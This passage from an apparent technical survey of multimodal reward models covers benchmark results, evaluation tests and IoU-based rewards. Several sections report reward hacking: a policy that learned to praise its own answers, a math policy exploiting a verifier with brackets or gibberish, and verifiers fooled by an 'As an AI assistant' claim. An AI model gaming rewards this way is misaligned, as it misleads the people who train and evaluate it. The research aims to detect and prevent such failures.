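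MM-RLHF's published reward model picked the preferred response 82% of the time on the project's own test, compared with 58.2% for GPT-4o. But it scored 50.2% on VL-RewardBench, about the same as guessing.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained their own version on about 200,000 pairs, with critiques written by GPT-4o. They say the original performed slightly better because of its human critiques, but in their tables it leads on only one of the two tests where both models appear. On Multimodal RewardBench, a 5,000-example test that also covers safety and coding, the original scored 67.1% and their version 63.9%. On VL-RewardBench, their version scored 62.8% and the original 51.0%, using macro averages that weight the test's three parts equally. The two models also learned from different preference data, so neither result isolates the value of human critiques.

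### Reasoning before the verdict: UnifiedReward-Think

A preference label records which of two responses is better, so a reward model can earn a verifiable reward for picking that response. This lets the model learn to reason through reinforcement learning without anyone writing critiques for every pair. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model this way in *R1-Reward*, but they had trouble when they applied existing algorithms such as Reinforce++ directly.

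In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to build UnifiedReward-Think from UnifiedReward, an earlier model that judges responses about images or videos as well as generated images and videos. Training UnifiedReward on all these tasks together had improved its performance on each.

The first stage, a cold start, taught the model the reasoning format. GPT-4o wrote reasoning for 5,000 pairs of generated images, and Wang, Li and colleagues kept only the examples that reached the right verdict. In the second stage, the model judged roughly 100,000 other pairs and was trained on its own reasoning for the pairs it got right, a method called rejection sampling. The third stage used GRPO on the pairs it got wrong. The model sampled eight judgements for each pair, and each judgement earned one point for the correct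 format and one for the correct verdict.

| Model | VL-RewardBench, overall | Hallucination part | Reasoning part |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5% | 58.1% | 65.1% |
| After the cold start | 66.9% | 56.7% | 65.2% |
| After rejection sampling | 72.1% | 64.9% | 65.4% |
| After GRPO | 73.8% | 72.7% | 66.0% |

When trained with GRPO on verdicts alone, without written reasoning, the model scored only 69.0% overall. Once it had learned to reason, it scored 73.1% even when it gave its verdict immediately. The written reasoning therefore seems to matter more during training than afterwards. Skipping it after training would let the model run with much less compute, although the model would still have to compare responses in pairs.

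There are only two possible verdicts, so a random guess earns the accuracy reward half the time. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that a correct verdict is still evidence of sound reasoning, because the model has to score each response on several criteria and add up the scores. This ties the verdict to the scores, but nothing checks whether the scores are based on the image.

Adding the scores also has the same weakness as VLFeedback's averaged ratings. One of the paper's examples gives equal weight to semantic accuracy, factual correctness and clarity, so a polished response that invents a mug could still beat a clumsy but accurate one, although a reader could see from the separate scores what went wrong.

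### Learning to judge mostly from text

Labeled comparisons of text responses are much easier to find than labeled comparisons about images. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Generative Multimodal Reward Modeling via Multi-Stage Reinforcement Learning*, therefore teach a VLM to judge text first. Their method, MSRL, has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from 40,000 text examples with written reasons, and then does reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preferences. The vision encoder stays frozen.
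2. It practises on 20,000 multimodal preferences in which captions written by GPT-5 replace the images and videos. A bonus of 0.2 rewards it for naming the type of task correctly.
3. It does reinforcement learning on 20,000 preferences with the original images and videos.

Between the second and third stages, the model learns to judge from images instead of captions. The caption-trained model writes several judgements of each pair, and a majority vote decides the verdict. The training example is the highest-confidence judgement that matches this verdict and has the right format. The model then learns to produce both the caption and that judgement from the image.

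MSRL raised the macro average on VL-RewardBench from 66.6% to 75.9% and accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench from 76.2% to 80.5%. Leaving out the first stage reduced performance by 6.9 percentage points on VL-RewardBench, and leaving out the second reduced it by 1.6 to 2.6 points. Without the third stage, the model still beat a generative reward model trained only on multimodal preferences.

Wang, Huo and colleagues conclude that most of the skill of judging transfers from text. The results fit that conclusion, but models can often pick the preferred response from its wording alone, so some of the gain may come from judging the text better rather than the image. The method also makes the judge depend on its own caption. If the caption mentions two mugs, the judge may reason consistently and still reject the response that correctly counts three.

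### Comparing the designs on the same data

Published reward models learn from different data, so it is hard to tell from their scores which design is best. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared the designs using the same set of about 200,000 pairs from MM-RLHF, VLFeedback and RLHF-V. The first two numeric columns show averages over each test's categories.

| Design | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Safety part | Coding part |
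|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 75.6% | 64.5% | 42.9% | 49.3% |
| Critique, then score | 62.8% | 63.9% | 78.5% | 52.3% |
| Verdict without reasoning | 73.1% | 69.3% | 75.3% | 55.5% |
| Reasoning, then verdict (R1-Reward) | 71.4% | 82.2% | 99.6% | 79.6% |

The scalar model has the highest average score on VL-RewardBench, but R1-Reward is far ahead on Multimodal RewardBench, mainly because of its safety and coding scores. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute that lead to knowledge the underlying VLM already had, and think suitable training data could let a scalar model catch up. They chose the scalar design because it needs little compute.

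The scalar model's lead also depends on the design of its head. With a single linear layer, the usual choice, its macro average on VL-RewardBench was 70.3%, which would put it behind both generative models. Two layers with a SiLU activation between them, a smooth function that lets the head learn more than a weighted sum, raised the average to 75.6%. With more layers the average was lower, at 70.8% for three, 68.6% for four and 72.7% for five. This uneven pattern suggests that some of these differences are noise.

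The choice of training data mattered more. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained separate reward models on eleven datasets and found that text-only preferences could be useful for judging responses about images. A model trained on 63,000 text-only pairs scored 82.3% on MM-RLHF's test, compared with 64.1% for one trained on two million pairs from MMPR, a multimodal dataset.

But text data worked much less well than multimodal data for teaching the model to catch visual errors. On the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, the text-trained model scored 62.6% and the MMPR-trained model 95.5%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues credit the text data with improving judgements about safety and mathematics, where much of the relevant information is in the words. Adding multimodal pairs did not improve a VLM's accuracy on text-only tests.

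Larger models brought modest gains. On VL-RewardBench, the score rose from 71.1% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 79.8% with 7 billion, but only to 82.8% with 32 billion. Averaging the rewards from a Qwen model and an InternVL model, which each scored 79.9% alone, raised the score to 83.4% without a model four times the size. Two common forms of regularisation, one that pulls rewards towards zero and another that adjusts them for length, gave no improvement.

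The final BaseReward model uses the two-layer head and was trained on 2.8 million preference pairs from seven datasets. Its macro average on VL-RewardBench is 80.9%, compared with 75.9% for MSRL, 72.3% for UnifiedReward-Think and 69.0% for Skywork-VL Reward. It was also trained on by far the most preference pairs of the four. On the coding part of Multimodal RewardBench, for which it had little relevant training data, it scored 50.3%, no better than chance.

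### What happened when policies trained on these rewards

A reward model can do well on fixed pairs of responses and still barely improve a policy trained with it. Wang, Wang and colleagues used Skywork-VL Reward to produce preference data, then trained a reasoning model on that data with Mixed Preference Optimization, which combines several preference signals. The model's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, rose from 69.2% to 73.5%. Preference data from the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised it to 71.2%, so the specialised reward model accounts for a little over half of the gain.

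Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested BaseReward as the reward for GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions with known answers so that they could compare learned rewards with a rule that gave 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. They sampled eight responses to each question. WildVision and LLaVA-Wild test open-ended conversation, and V\* tests the perception of small details.

| Reward used in training | WildVision | LLaVA-Wild | Hallucination | V\* | MathVista |
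|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4 | 82.3 | 43.1 | 74.9 | 61.8 |
| R1-Reward | 51.4 | 82.7 | 44.9 | 74.9 | 61.2 |
| Exact-match rule | 46.4 | 80.3 | 46.3 | 74.8 | 63.1 |
| BaseReward | 54.0 | 84.0 | 45.4 | 75.9 | 60.9 |
| Rule, with BaseReward for other answers | 54.0 | 85.0 | 47.5 | 75.4 | 64.3 |

BaseReward improved the policy's conversation but left it slightly worse at mathematics than before training, while the rule improved mathematics and made conversation worse. The rule also reduced hallucination more than BaseReward did, even though BaseReward identifies the less hallucinated response in 92% of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs.

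The paper claims that policies trained with BaseReward beat those trained with R1-Reward on every benchmark, but the R1-Reward policy scored 0.3 points higher on MathVista and 0.1 higher on MMBench, a general test. The two policies never differ by more than 2.6 points in the paper's results, although BaseReward itself leads R1-Reward by more than nine on VL-RewardBench. BaseReward's practical advantage was speed, because R1-Reward had to write 56 comparisons for each question, which took up much of the training time.

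The combined reward did best overall. It gives 1 to a response that matches the known answer, and otherwise passes BaseReward's score $r$ through a sigmoid, so that

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches the known answer} \\ \sigma(r(y)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correct response always gets the highest reward, but a wrong one can get almost as much. Suppose one of four responses to the mug question is correct, and BaseReward gives the wrong ones scores of 3, 0 and −3. The rewards are then 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, which GRPO turns into advantages of about +0.97, +0.85, −0.32 and −1.49. The update reinforces the highest-scoring wrong answer almost as strongly as the correct one.

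The formula also depends on where the scores are centred, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. If all the scores were high, the sigmoid would give every wrong answer almost the full reward. The results suggest that this didn't happen with BaseReward, but anyone reusing the formula should check their own model's scores.

### Generative RLHF-V and the policy that praised itself

R1-Reward used its 56 comparisons to turn verdicts on pairs into a reward for each response. *Generative RLHF-V* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) builds its whole method around this problem.

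Zhou, Ji and colleagues first train a generative reward model by reinforcement learning. Given two responses, the model generates principles for comparing them, assesses each response against those principles, and gives each a score. It receives a reward of +1 if the preferred response scores higher and −1 if it scores lower or the scores are tied. The preference label is the only training signal for the choice of principles. An earlier method for text models supplied reference principles, but the researchers found that letting the model develop its own worked better with images. Accuracy on types of comparison outside the training data improved by an average of 20.4%.

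The policy then generates a group of responses to each question, and the reward model compares them in pairs. This makes the reward more precise, because comparing an answer with seven others shows whether it belongs near the top, middle or bottom of the group, while a win over one poor response reveals little about its quality. In the paper's example, an accurate and comprehensive answer scores highest, and a rougher one that still identifies the image correctly comes second, ahead of two others.

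Across four VLMs and seven benchmarks, the method improved performance by 18.1%, compared with 5.3% for ordinary RLHF. Within the range tested, the gain grew almost linearly with the number of responses in the group, but removing either the reinforcement-trained reward model or the grouped comparison eliminated this growth. If the reward model compares each pair once, the number of comparisons grows faster than the gain, from 6 for four responses to 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen.

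Zhou, Ji and colleagues also report a clear case of reward hacking. When they trained the reward model for too long and then over-trained a policy against it, the policy learned to praise its own answers. For instance, it might add to its answer to the mug question that the answer is complete and that every detail matches the photograph. It can add this just as easily when the count is wrong. A reward model that reasons in words may be especially vulnerable, because the response supplies the argument that the reward model would need to justify a high score.

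The self-praising policies also scored exceptionally high on benchmarks that use other VLMs as judges. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) recommends confirming gains in the training reward with separate judgements or task-specific tests. In this case a separate judgement would have confirmed a false gain, because self-praise raised the benchmark judges' scores as well as the reward model's. Self-praise does not raise scores on a test with known answers, such as the number of mugs in a photograph.

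## Testing a reward model before training with it

The policies that learned to praise themselves also scored well with the judges on other benchmarks, so a finished policy's high score doesn't show that its reward model was sound. It is also cheaper to find a fault before training than after it. Five tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, look for different faults:

1. Measure accuracy on held-out pairs from the datasets the reward model trained on. A low score means it hasn't learned the preferences at all.
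2. Measure accuracy on datasets that other people built by other methods. A large drop means it learned the habits of one dataset.
3. Repeat both tests with the images removed. If accuracy barely falls, the wording was enough to identify the preferred response.
4. Edit the responses. Changing "three mugs" to "two mugs" should lower a correct answer's score, while adding a cheerful sentence should hardly affect it.
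5. Run a short trial of optimisation. Let the reward model pick the best of many responses, or train a policy against it briefly, and have an oracle judge grade the results. An oracle judge is a stronger evaluator, human or model, that estimates true quality and plays no part in the reward. If the reward rises and the oracle's grades do not, the reward model has failed.

### What the benchmarks contain

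Public benchmarks supply ready-made pairs for the second test. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models on three of these benchmarks. The paper's own model, also called DT2IT-MRM, is a scalar model built on Qwen3-VL-8B and trained on 929,000 pairs. The margins of error below are 95% ranges calculated from the number of benchmark pairs.

| Benchmark | Pairs | What the pairs cover | Highest score in the comparison | Margin of error |
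|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,247 | General questions, hallucination, reasoning | 83.5% (DT2IT-MRM) | ±2.1 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 4,711 | Correctness, preference, knowledge, mathematics and coding, safety, visual questions | 79.3% (DT2IT-MRM) | ±1.2 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | Multiple-choice, long and short answers, safety, video | 91.8% (BaseReward) | ±4.1 |

GPT-5.2, the newest commercial model in the comparison, scored 70.2%, 75.3% and 68.2% as a judge without special training. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

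Some published scores are doubtful. BaseReward beats DT2IT-MRM on all three parts of VL-RewardBench, with 68.6%, 92.2% and 81.8% against 63.0%, 91.3% and 76.7%, yet its overall accuracy is lower, at 82.2% against 83.5%. Overall accuracy is an average over the parts, so these figures can't all be right if both models were tested on the same questions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out the inconsistency and add that nobody can rerun BaseReward because its developers have not released it.

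The problem with R1-Reward is more serious because, according to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, its developers always put the preferred response first when they tested it. A judge that always chose the first response would score 100% on such a test and about 50% if the order were shuffled. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the released model, its macro average on VL-RewardBench was 46.6% instead of the published 71.4%, and its score on Multimodal RewardBench was 53.0% instead of 82.2%. Many of its outputs fell into repetitive loops with no readable verdict, so the new scores reflect both poor judgement and broken output. In either case, R1-Reward's large lead over scalar models on safety and coding is no longer good evidence that reasoning before the verdict helps.

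A reward model has position bias if it favours a response because of where it appears. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that video benchmarks are highly susceptible to this bias when each pair is judged only once, and uses a majority vote over several judgements instead. It is simpler to show every pair in both orders and give credit only when the model prefers the right response both times.

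MM-RLHF-RewardBench has so few pairs that a single one changes a model's score by 0.6 percentage points. It also favours models trained on MM-RLHF data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 of MM-RLHF's training pairs, and it scored 94.7% on this benchmark, higher than BaseReward. On VL-RewardBench the same model scored 51.2%, about the same as guessing.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), introduced by Yushi Hu and others in 2025, is more of a new test than a larger version of the first. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists its four tasks as generating images from text, editing images, producing text and images together, and reasoning about images. Only the last resembles the work of most VLMs that answer in text. Scores are lower than on the first version. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026)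 reports that Qwen3-VL-32B prompted as a judge averaged 64.6% over the four tasks, and a small reward model built on top of it averaged 59.9%.

### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

All these scores count how often the preferred response comes out ahead. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10.

They also involve only two responses at a time, whereas GRPO compares a whole group. Suppose one of eight answers to the mug question is correct, and the reward model ranks it above any given wrong answer 90% of the time. If the errors were independent, the correct answer would come first only $0.9^7$, or about 48%, of the time. Real errors tend to overlap, so the true figure is usually higher. MM-RLHF-RewardBench has a stricter score, Acc+, that gives credit for a prompt only if every pair is in the right order. On this measure, BaseReward falls from 91.8% to 80.4%, and GPT-5.2 from 68.2%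 to 41.3%. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) provides an image benchmark in which people ranked the responses of eight models, and a video benchmark based on 94,000 crowdsourced comparisons.

An average score can also rank reward models by something irrelevant, such as response length. Li, Fan and colleagues train reward models that consist of a single linear layer applied to the internal state of a frozen Qwen3-VL. They train the layer to score a web caption above a copy with one fact changed, such as a blue fence in place of a red one. On the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the 8-billion version 18.7%. These scores had little to do with safety. They followed response length, and one version happened to favor longer responses while the other favored shorter ones. The safety part determines which version ranks higher. The smaller one leads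 by 70.8% to 65.9% overall, but the larger one leads by 65.8% to 60.2% on five categories that exclude safety.

Even without such an artefact, two models with nearly the same score can reward different behaviour. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two more of these layers, one on edits that were easy for CLIP, an older image-text model, to detect, and one on edits that were hard for it. They scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the same five categories, which gives a developer little basis for choosing between them. But on VL-RewardBench, the layer trained on hard edits scored higher on the hallucination part (78.4% against 72.0%) and lower on the reasoning part (56.8% against 63.4%).

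Benchmark pairs also come from other models, while a reward model in use has to score the policy's own responses. To test whether this matters, Li, Fan and colleagues had Qwen3-VL write 16 responses per prompt, checked them automatically for nonexistent objects, and trained a layer to separate correct responses from incorrect ones. This layer scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for layers trained on edited captions. But when it was used to pick the best of 16 captions, the hallucination rate fell by 5.1 points relative to the model's ordinary captions, while the higher-scoring layers brought no such improvement. The result has limited generality because the same automatic check supplied the training labels and measured the outcome.

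A benchmark score may be a fair guide for some judges and tasks. VL-RewardBench reports a correlation above 0.9 between a generative judge's score on its benchmark and the judge's success at picking the best answers to MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images. Li, Fan and colleagues did not find the same for their scalar models, and recommend testing a reward model on samples from the policy it will train.

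Those samples should also match the length and form of current policies' responses. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* notes that responses average 133 and 104 tokens in two earlier video benchmarks but 1,143 in its own, because current policies write a long chain of thought before answering. A judge that does well on two-sentence answers may still lose track of the visual input over a page of reasoning.

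### Accuracy on other datasets and without images

The most thorough study of the second and third tests is *The Devil Is in the Details*, which found text-only shortcuts in POVID and other preference data. Li, Wen and colleagues trained a separate InternVL2-8B reward model on each of three datasets, then tested each model on held-out pairs from all three.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
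|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The models averaged 91.4% on new examples from their own dataset. They averaged 68.1% on the other two datasets, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The model with a perfect score on POVID did no better than guessing on RLHF-V, even though both datasets reward accurate descriptions of the picture.

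The images contributed little to the high scores. When Li, Wen and colleagues removed them from both training and testing, average accuracy within the same dataset fell by only 1.2 percentage points. A model trained and tested without images still identified POVID's preferred responses 99.5% of the time.

This test is worth running in both forms. Training and testing a reward model without images measures how much of a dataset can be solved from the wording. Removing the images from a finished multimodal model's input shows whether that model relies on them. The first form can be run before training the full model, and a high score on it is a reason to change the data.

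Several obvious fixes did not help much. The preferred response is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's pairs and 31.5% of POVID's, so length is one clue to which response is preferred. But text-only models were still highly accurate after Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test pairs, so other clues remained. Increasing the VLFeedback training data from 3,000 instructions to 79,000 raised accuracy on the other datasets from 78.8% to 79.3%. Splitting each image into more pieces, which lets the model pick up finer detail, helped a little with two of the three datasets. Larger models did better overall, but models of every size did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V.

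### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

Low accuracy on another dataset could have many causes. Li, Wen and colleagues use a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD) to find out how much a reward model depends on text-only shortcuts. They first train a text-only copy, which starts from the same weights and learns from the same pairs without the images. They then divide the pairs of another dataset into those the copy gets right, $S_{\text{right}}$, and those it gets wrong, $S_{\text{wrong}}$. SFD is the difference in the full model's accuracy on the two groups:

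$$\mathrm{SFD} = \mathrm{Acc}(S_{\text{right}}) - \mathrm{Acc}(S_{\text{wrong}})$$

Suppose the test has 100 pairs and the text-only copy gets 60 right. One reward model, which has the images, gets 54 of those 60 right (90%) and 14 of the other 40 (35%), so its SFD is 55 points. A second reward model gets 41 of the 60 right (68.3%) and 27 of the 40 (67.5%), so its SFD is 0.8 points. Both models have an overall accuracy of 68%, but the first repeats 26 of the text-only copy's 40 mistakes, while the second repeats 13.

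Across the six combinations of training and test data, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. The real models therefore behaved more like the first example than the second.

Shortcuts may not explain all of this gap. Both models are likely to misjudge a mislabeled or unusually difficult pair, which would raise SFD even if the full model used every image properly. Comparing two full models trained separately on the same data would give a baseline for how much errors overlap.

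### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

The text-only copy can also help with training. Li, Wen and colleagues train it alongside the full model, and use its mistakes to find the pairs for which the wording is not enough. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the full model's Bradley-Terry loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the text-only copy's loss. The full model's loss on that pair is then multiplied by

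$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

Suppose the full model puts the preferred response ahead by 1 on each of two pairs, for a loss of 0.31. In the first pair, the rejected caption ends with a flourish like POVID's, and the text-only copy already puts the preferred caption ahead by 3. The copy's loss is 0.05, so the pair's weight is 0.13. In the second pair, the captions differ only in "mug" and "bowl", and the copy puts the rejected caption ahead by 2. The copy's loss is 2.13, so the weight is 0.87. The pair that requires the photograph therefore counts more than six times as much as the other. The weights change as both models learn. Developers discard the copy after training, so the finished reward model takes no more compute to run.

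Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and SFD fell in every combination. Accuracy within the same dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%, as one would expect if the model relied less on clues that work only there. The method also improved smaller versions of InternVL2, by 6.4 points with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 with 4 billion.

This is a good result for a change that needs no new data, but the change can't supply information the data lacks. If every pair in a dataset has a textual giveaway, it has no pairs to emphasise. The tests also used only one model family and three datasets, which mostly concern descriptions and questions about photographs.

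### Edited responses and misled judges

Making a few edits to an example can reveal a shortcut that a reward model's accuracy does not show. Li, Wen and colleagues slightly reworded both responses in a POVID-style example without changing which was correct. Neither the full reward model nor the text-only copy scored the correct response higher.

The best edits change only one fact. Li, Fan and colleagues avoided POVID's problem when training on altered captions because edits such as swapping "red" for "blue" keep the author, length and style the same, while POVID's edits added descriptive phrases. The same researchers also trained a model to prefer human captions to a VLM's captions of the same images, which differ in author, length and style. That model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and consistently picked captions with more hallucinations.

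A program made 22,000 pairs with such edits in 10 seconds on a single processor core, so a developer can quickly produce a similar test set from any collection of accurate captions. The developer still needs to run the test without the images, because the reward model could score a red fire engine above a blue one without using the photograph, since red ones are more common.

Edits should also include additions that ought to make no difference. The clearest evidence comes from text-only mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers that compare a model's answer with the correct one. They replaced the answers to 471 problems with 13 kinds of nonsense or manipulation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 30% of answers that opened with a claim such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct", and 30% of those consisting of an empty symbol such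 as an opening bracket. Larger models usually did better, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted 38% of one kind of false answer. xVerify-3B was the most resistant, accepting at most about 1% of each of the main kinds. It is a discriminative verifier, which means it gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning.

Even unedited visual evidence can mislead a judge. In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), VLMs estimated task progress from videos of robots. All the models sometimes missed brief events, misjudged objects partly out of view, or gave credit because an object was near its goal. The equivalent test for a photograph would show a mug almost hidden by the toaster, or a bowl where a mug usually stands.

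### A short trial of optimisation

The mildest test of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N responses and the reward model picks one. As N grows, the selection increasingly favours responses that the reward model overrates. Li, Wen and colleagues used their reward models to choose among 64 responses from InternVL2-8B, and GPT-4o graded the chosen ones. MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench test general abilities, and MMHal-V is a version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge also receives the image.

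| Reward model that made the choice | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary response) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, shortcut-aware | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, shortcut-aware | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, shortcut-aware | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

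The standard RLHF-V reward model had 87% accuracy on held-out pairs, but the responses it chose scored lower on MM-Vet than an ordinary response did. The POVID reward model had a perfect held-out score, yet it lowered the result on LLaVA-Bench. Shortcut-aware training improved all nine results, although some gains were small.

The trial should cover several kinds of task. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used Skywork-VL Reward to choose among four responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score on LLaVA-Wilder, a test of open-ended conversation, rose from 70.6 to 78.8, but the score on MM-Vet fell from 57.8 to 54.9.

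Best-of-N can find only errors that the policy already makes, but a policy can learn new ones during training, as happened with the mathematics verifiers. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using a rule to accept matching answers and a small language model to check the ones the rule rejected. They then fine-tuned the small model to verify answers. On the answers the rule rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

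The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the original but worse for training. The editing test gave some warning of this, because the verifier accepted 35% of false answers with a misleading opening, up from 22% before fine-tuning. After about 450 iterations the reward jumped, but the grades from the oracle judge, GPT-4o, did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to earn the reward with a single bracket or a long string of gibberish. The policy's best average on mathematics tests was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% using the original verifier and 55.0% using the rule alone. With xVerify-3B as the verifier, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's estimate throughout.

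The faulty verifier would have passed a trial of 300 iterations, so a short trial can't replace checking an oracle's grades during the full run. The original verifier caused no trouble in training, even though it accepted 24% of the empty symbols in the editing test. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find this flaw. A stronger policy might find it, so the fourth test is worth running even when the fifth goes well.

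A visual example comes from robotics, again a different setting because the policy controls a robot arm instead of writing text. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used a VLM to judge from video whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg. The VLM often reported success while the robot was still picking up the nut. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

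Their remedy shows that the type of error can matter more than accuracy. A second VLM rewrites the task instruction using a few successful demonstrations, and the selection gives false alarms a hundred times the weight of missed successes. On one task, which involves moving a can, the original instruction recognised every success but also gave a reward for 26% of the unfinished clips. The new one gave no false rewards but recognised only 69% of successes. Averaged over the two groups, accuracy fell from 87% to 84%, yet the robot learned the task much better. A missed success only slows learning down, whereas a policy will seek out a false one and repeat it. (The accuracies come from the same three demonstrations that guided the rewriting, so they are probably optimistic.)

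Schroeder and colleagues claim that a VLM trained for the job can resist this kind of reward hacking. Their model, SOLE-R1, writes a short chain of thought about each moment of a video and then estimates the robot's progress. With this estimate as the only reward, robots starting from random movements reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks. They did so on 7 tasks with rewards from GPT-5 and on 5 with rewards from Gemini. GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly because they reported progress that hadn't happened. When SOLE-R1 failed, it more often detected that the robot was not succeeding but gave rewards too flat or noisy to learn from.

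Training on videos of things going wrong seems to account for part of this. The training data included demonstrations with random mistakes added and clips played backwards, and a version trained mostly on expert demonstrations was hacked more often. Removing the chain of thought mainly made the rewards less informative. Reasoning in words therefore helped SOLE-R1, but in the mathematics tests, verifiers that reasoned in words tended to be easier to exploit than those that gave a direct verdict. Schroeder and colleagues say that policies can still exploit SOLE-R1's errors in unfamiliar conditions, and that a physical robot needs separate safety limits and monitoring.

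## Scoring boxes and detections with rules

When the response is a bounding box, a short calculation can replace the reward model. For example, an annotator draws a box around a mug, the policy outputs four numbers that define its own box, and a program measures how closely the two boxes match. Even a rule this simple can reward the wrong behaviour. In one well-documented case, training with such a rule made a VLM worse at finding objects.

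### Intersection over union

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the annotator's box is [10, 10, 50, 50] and the policy's is [20, 20, 60, 60]. Each is 40 by 40 units and has an area of 1,600. They share a square of 30 by 30, or 900 units. Together they cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 900 = 2,300 units, so the IoU is 900 / 2,300 ≈ 0.39. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes with no overlap score 0.

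A model can't score well on IoU by shrinking a box to almost nothing or stretching it over the whole image. With coordinates from 0 to 1000, a one-unit box inside the mug scores 1/1,600 and a box around the whole image scores 1,600/1,000,000, both below 0.002.

The same shift in position lowers IoU much more for a small object than for a large one. Moving the mug's box by 10 units both horizontally and vertically reduced its IoU to 0.39, but the same shift for an object 400 units wide and high would leave an IoU of 0.91.

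A rule can use the IoU as the reward, or it can set a threshold, often 0.5, and give 1 above it and 0 below. Suppose four sampled boxes have IoUs of 0.45, 0.39, 0.20 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, they all get 0 and GRPO learns nothing from them. With continuous IoU, their advantages are about +1.17, +0.74, −0.60 and −1.31, so the policy moves towards the better boxes. Once the boxes are good, a threshold is safer, because GRPO can magnify differences in continuous IoU that are smaller than the annotator's error.

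Neither version helps when no box overlaps the object. For a mug at [10, 10, 50, 50], a box at [51, 10, 91, 50] is one unit away and a box at [900, 900, 940, 940] is much farther, but both have an IoU of 0. The policy therefore gets no signal that the first box was closer.

### One phrase, one box

The simplest use of IoU is referring expression comprehension, in which the model reads a phrase such as "the mug beside the sink" and draws one box. For VLM-R1, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on this task with GRPO, sampling eight responses to each question. The reward was the IoU, plus 1 if the reasoning and the box were in the required format. When all eight responses have the right format, each gets the extra 1, so it doesn't affect the advantages.

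The training phrases came from three versions of RefCOCO, a dataset in which phrases describe objects by their position or appearance. Shen and colleagues also tested the model on LISA-Grounding, where it has to work out which object a description refers to, for example by using knowledge of what a goalkeeper does to find one. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same data.

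| Test | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 88.7 | 88.7 | 90.55 |
| RefCOCO+ | 81.95 | 82.25 | 84.3 |
| RefCOCOg | 86.05 | 85.95 | 87.1 |
| LISA-Grounding | 56.51 | 54.82 | 63.14 |

Reinforcement learning improved performance slightly on familiar phrases and much more on LISA-Grounding, where supervised training made it slightly worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that the policy learned reasoning that carries over to harder questions.

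The timing suggests that the policy may instead have started to apply knowledge it already had, prompted by the instruction to think before answering. After 100 of the 600 training steps, the LISA-Grounding score had already reached 61.82 while the RefCOCO scores had barely moved, so the policy is unlikely to have become much better at drawing boxes by then.

### How listing everything became profitable

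Open-vocabulary detection is harder to score. The model receives a list of labels and has to box every matching object, leaving out labels that don't apply. A scoring rule must account for wrong labels, missed objects and extra boxes as well as overlap.

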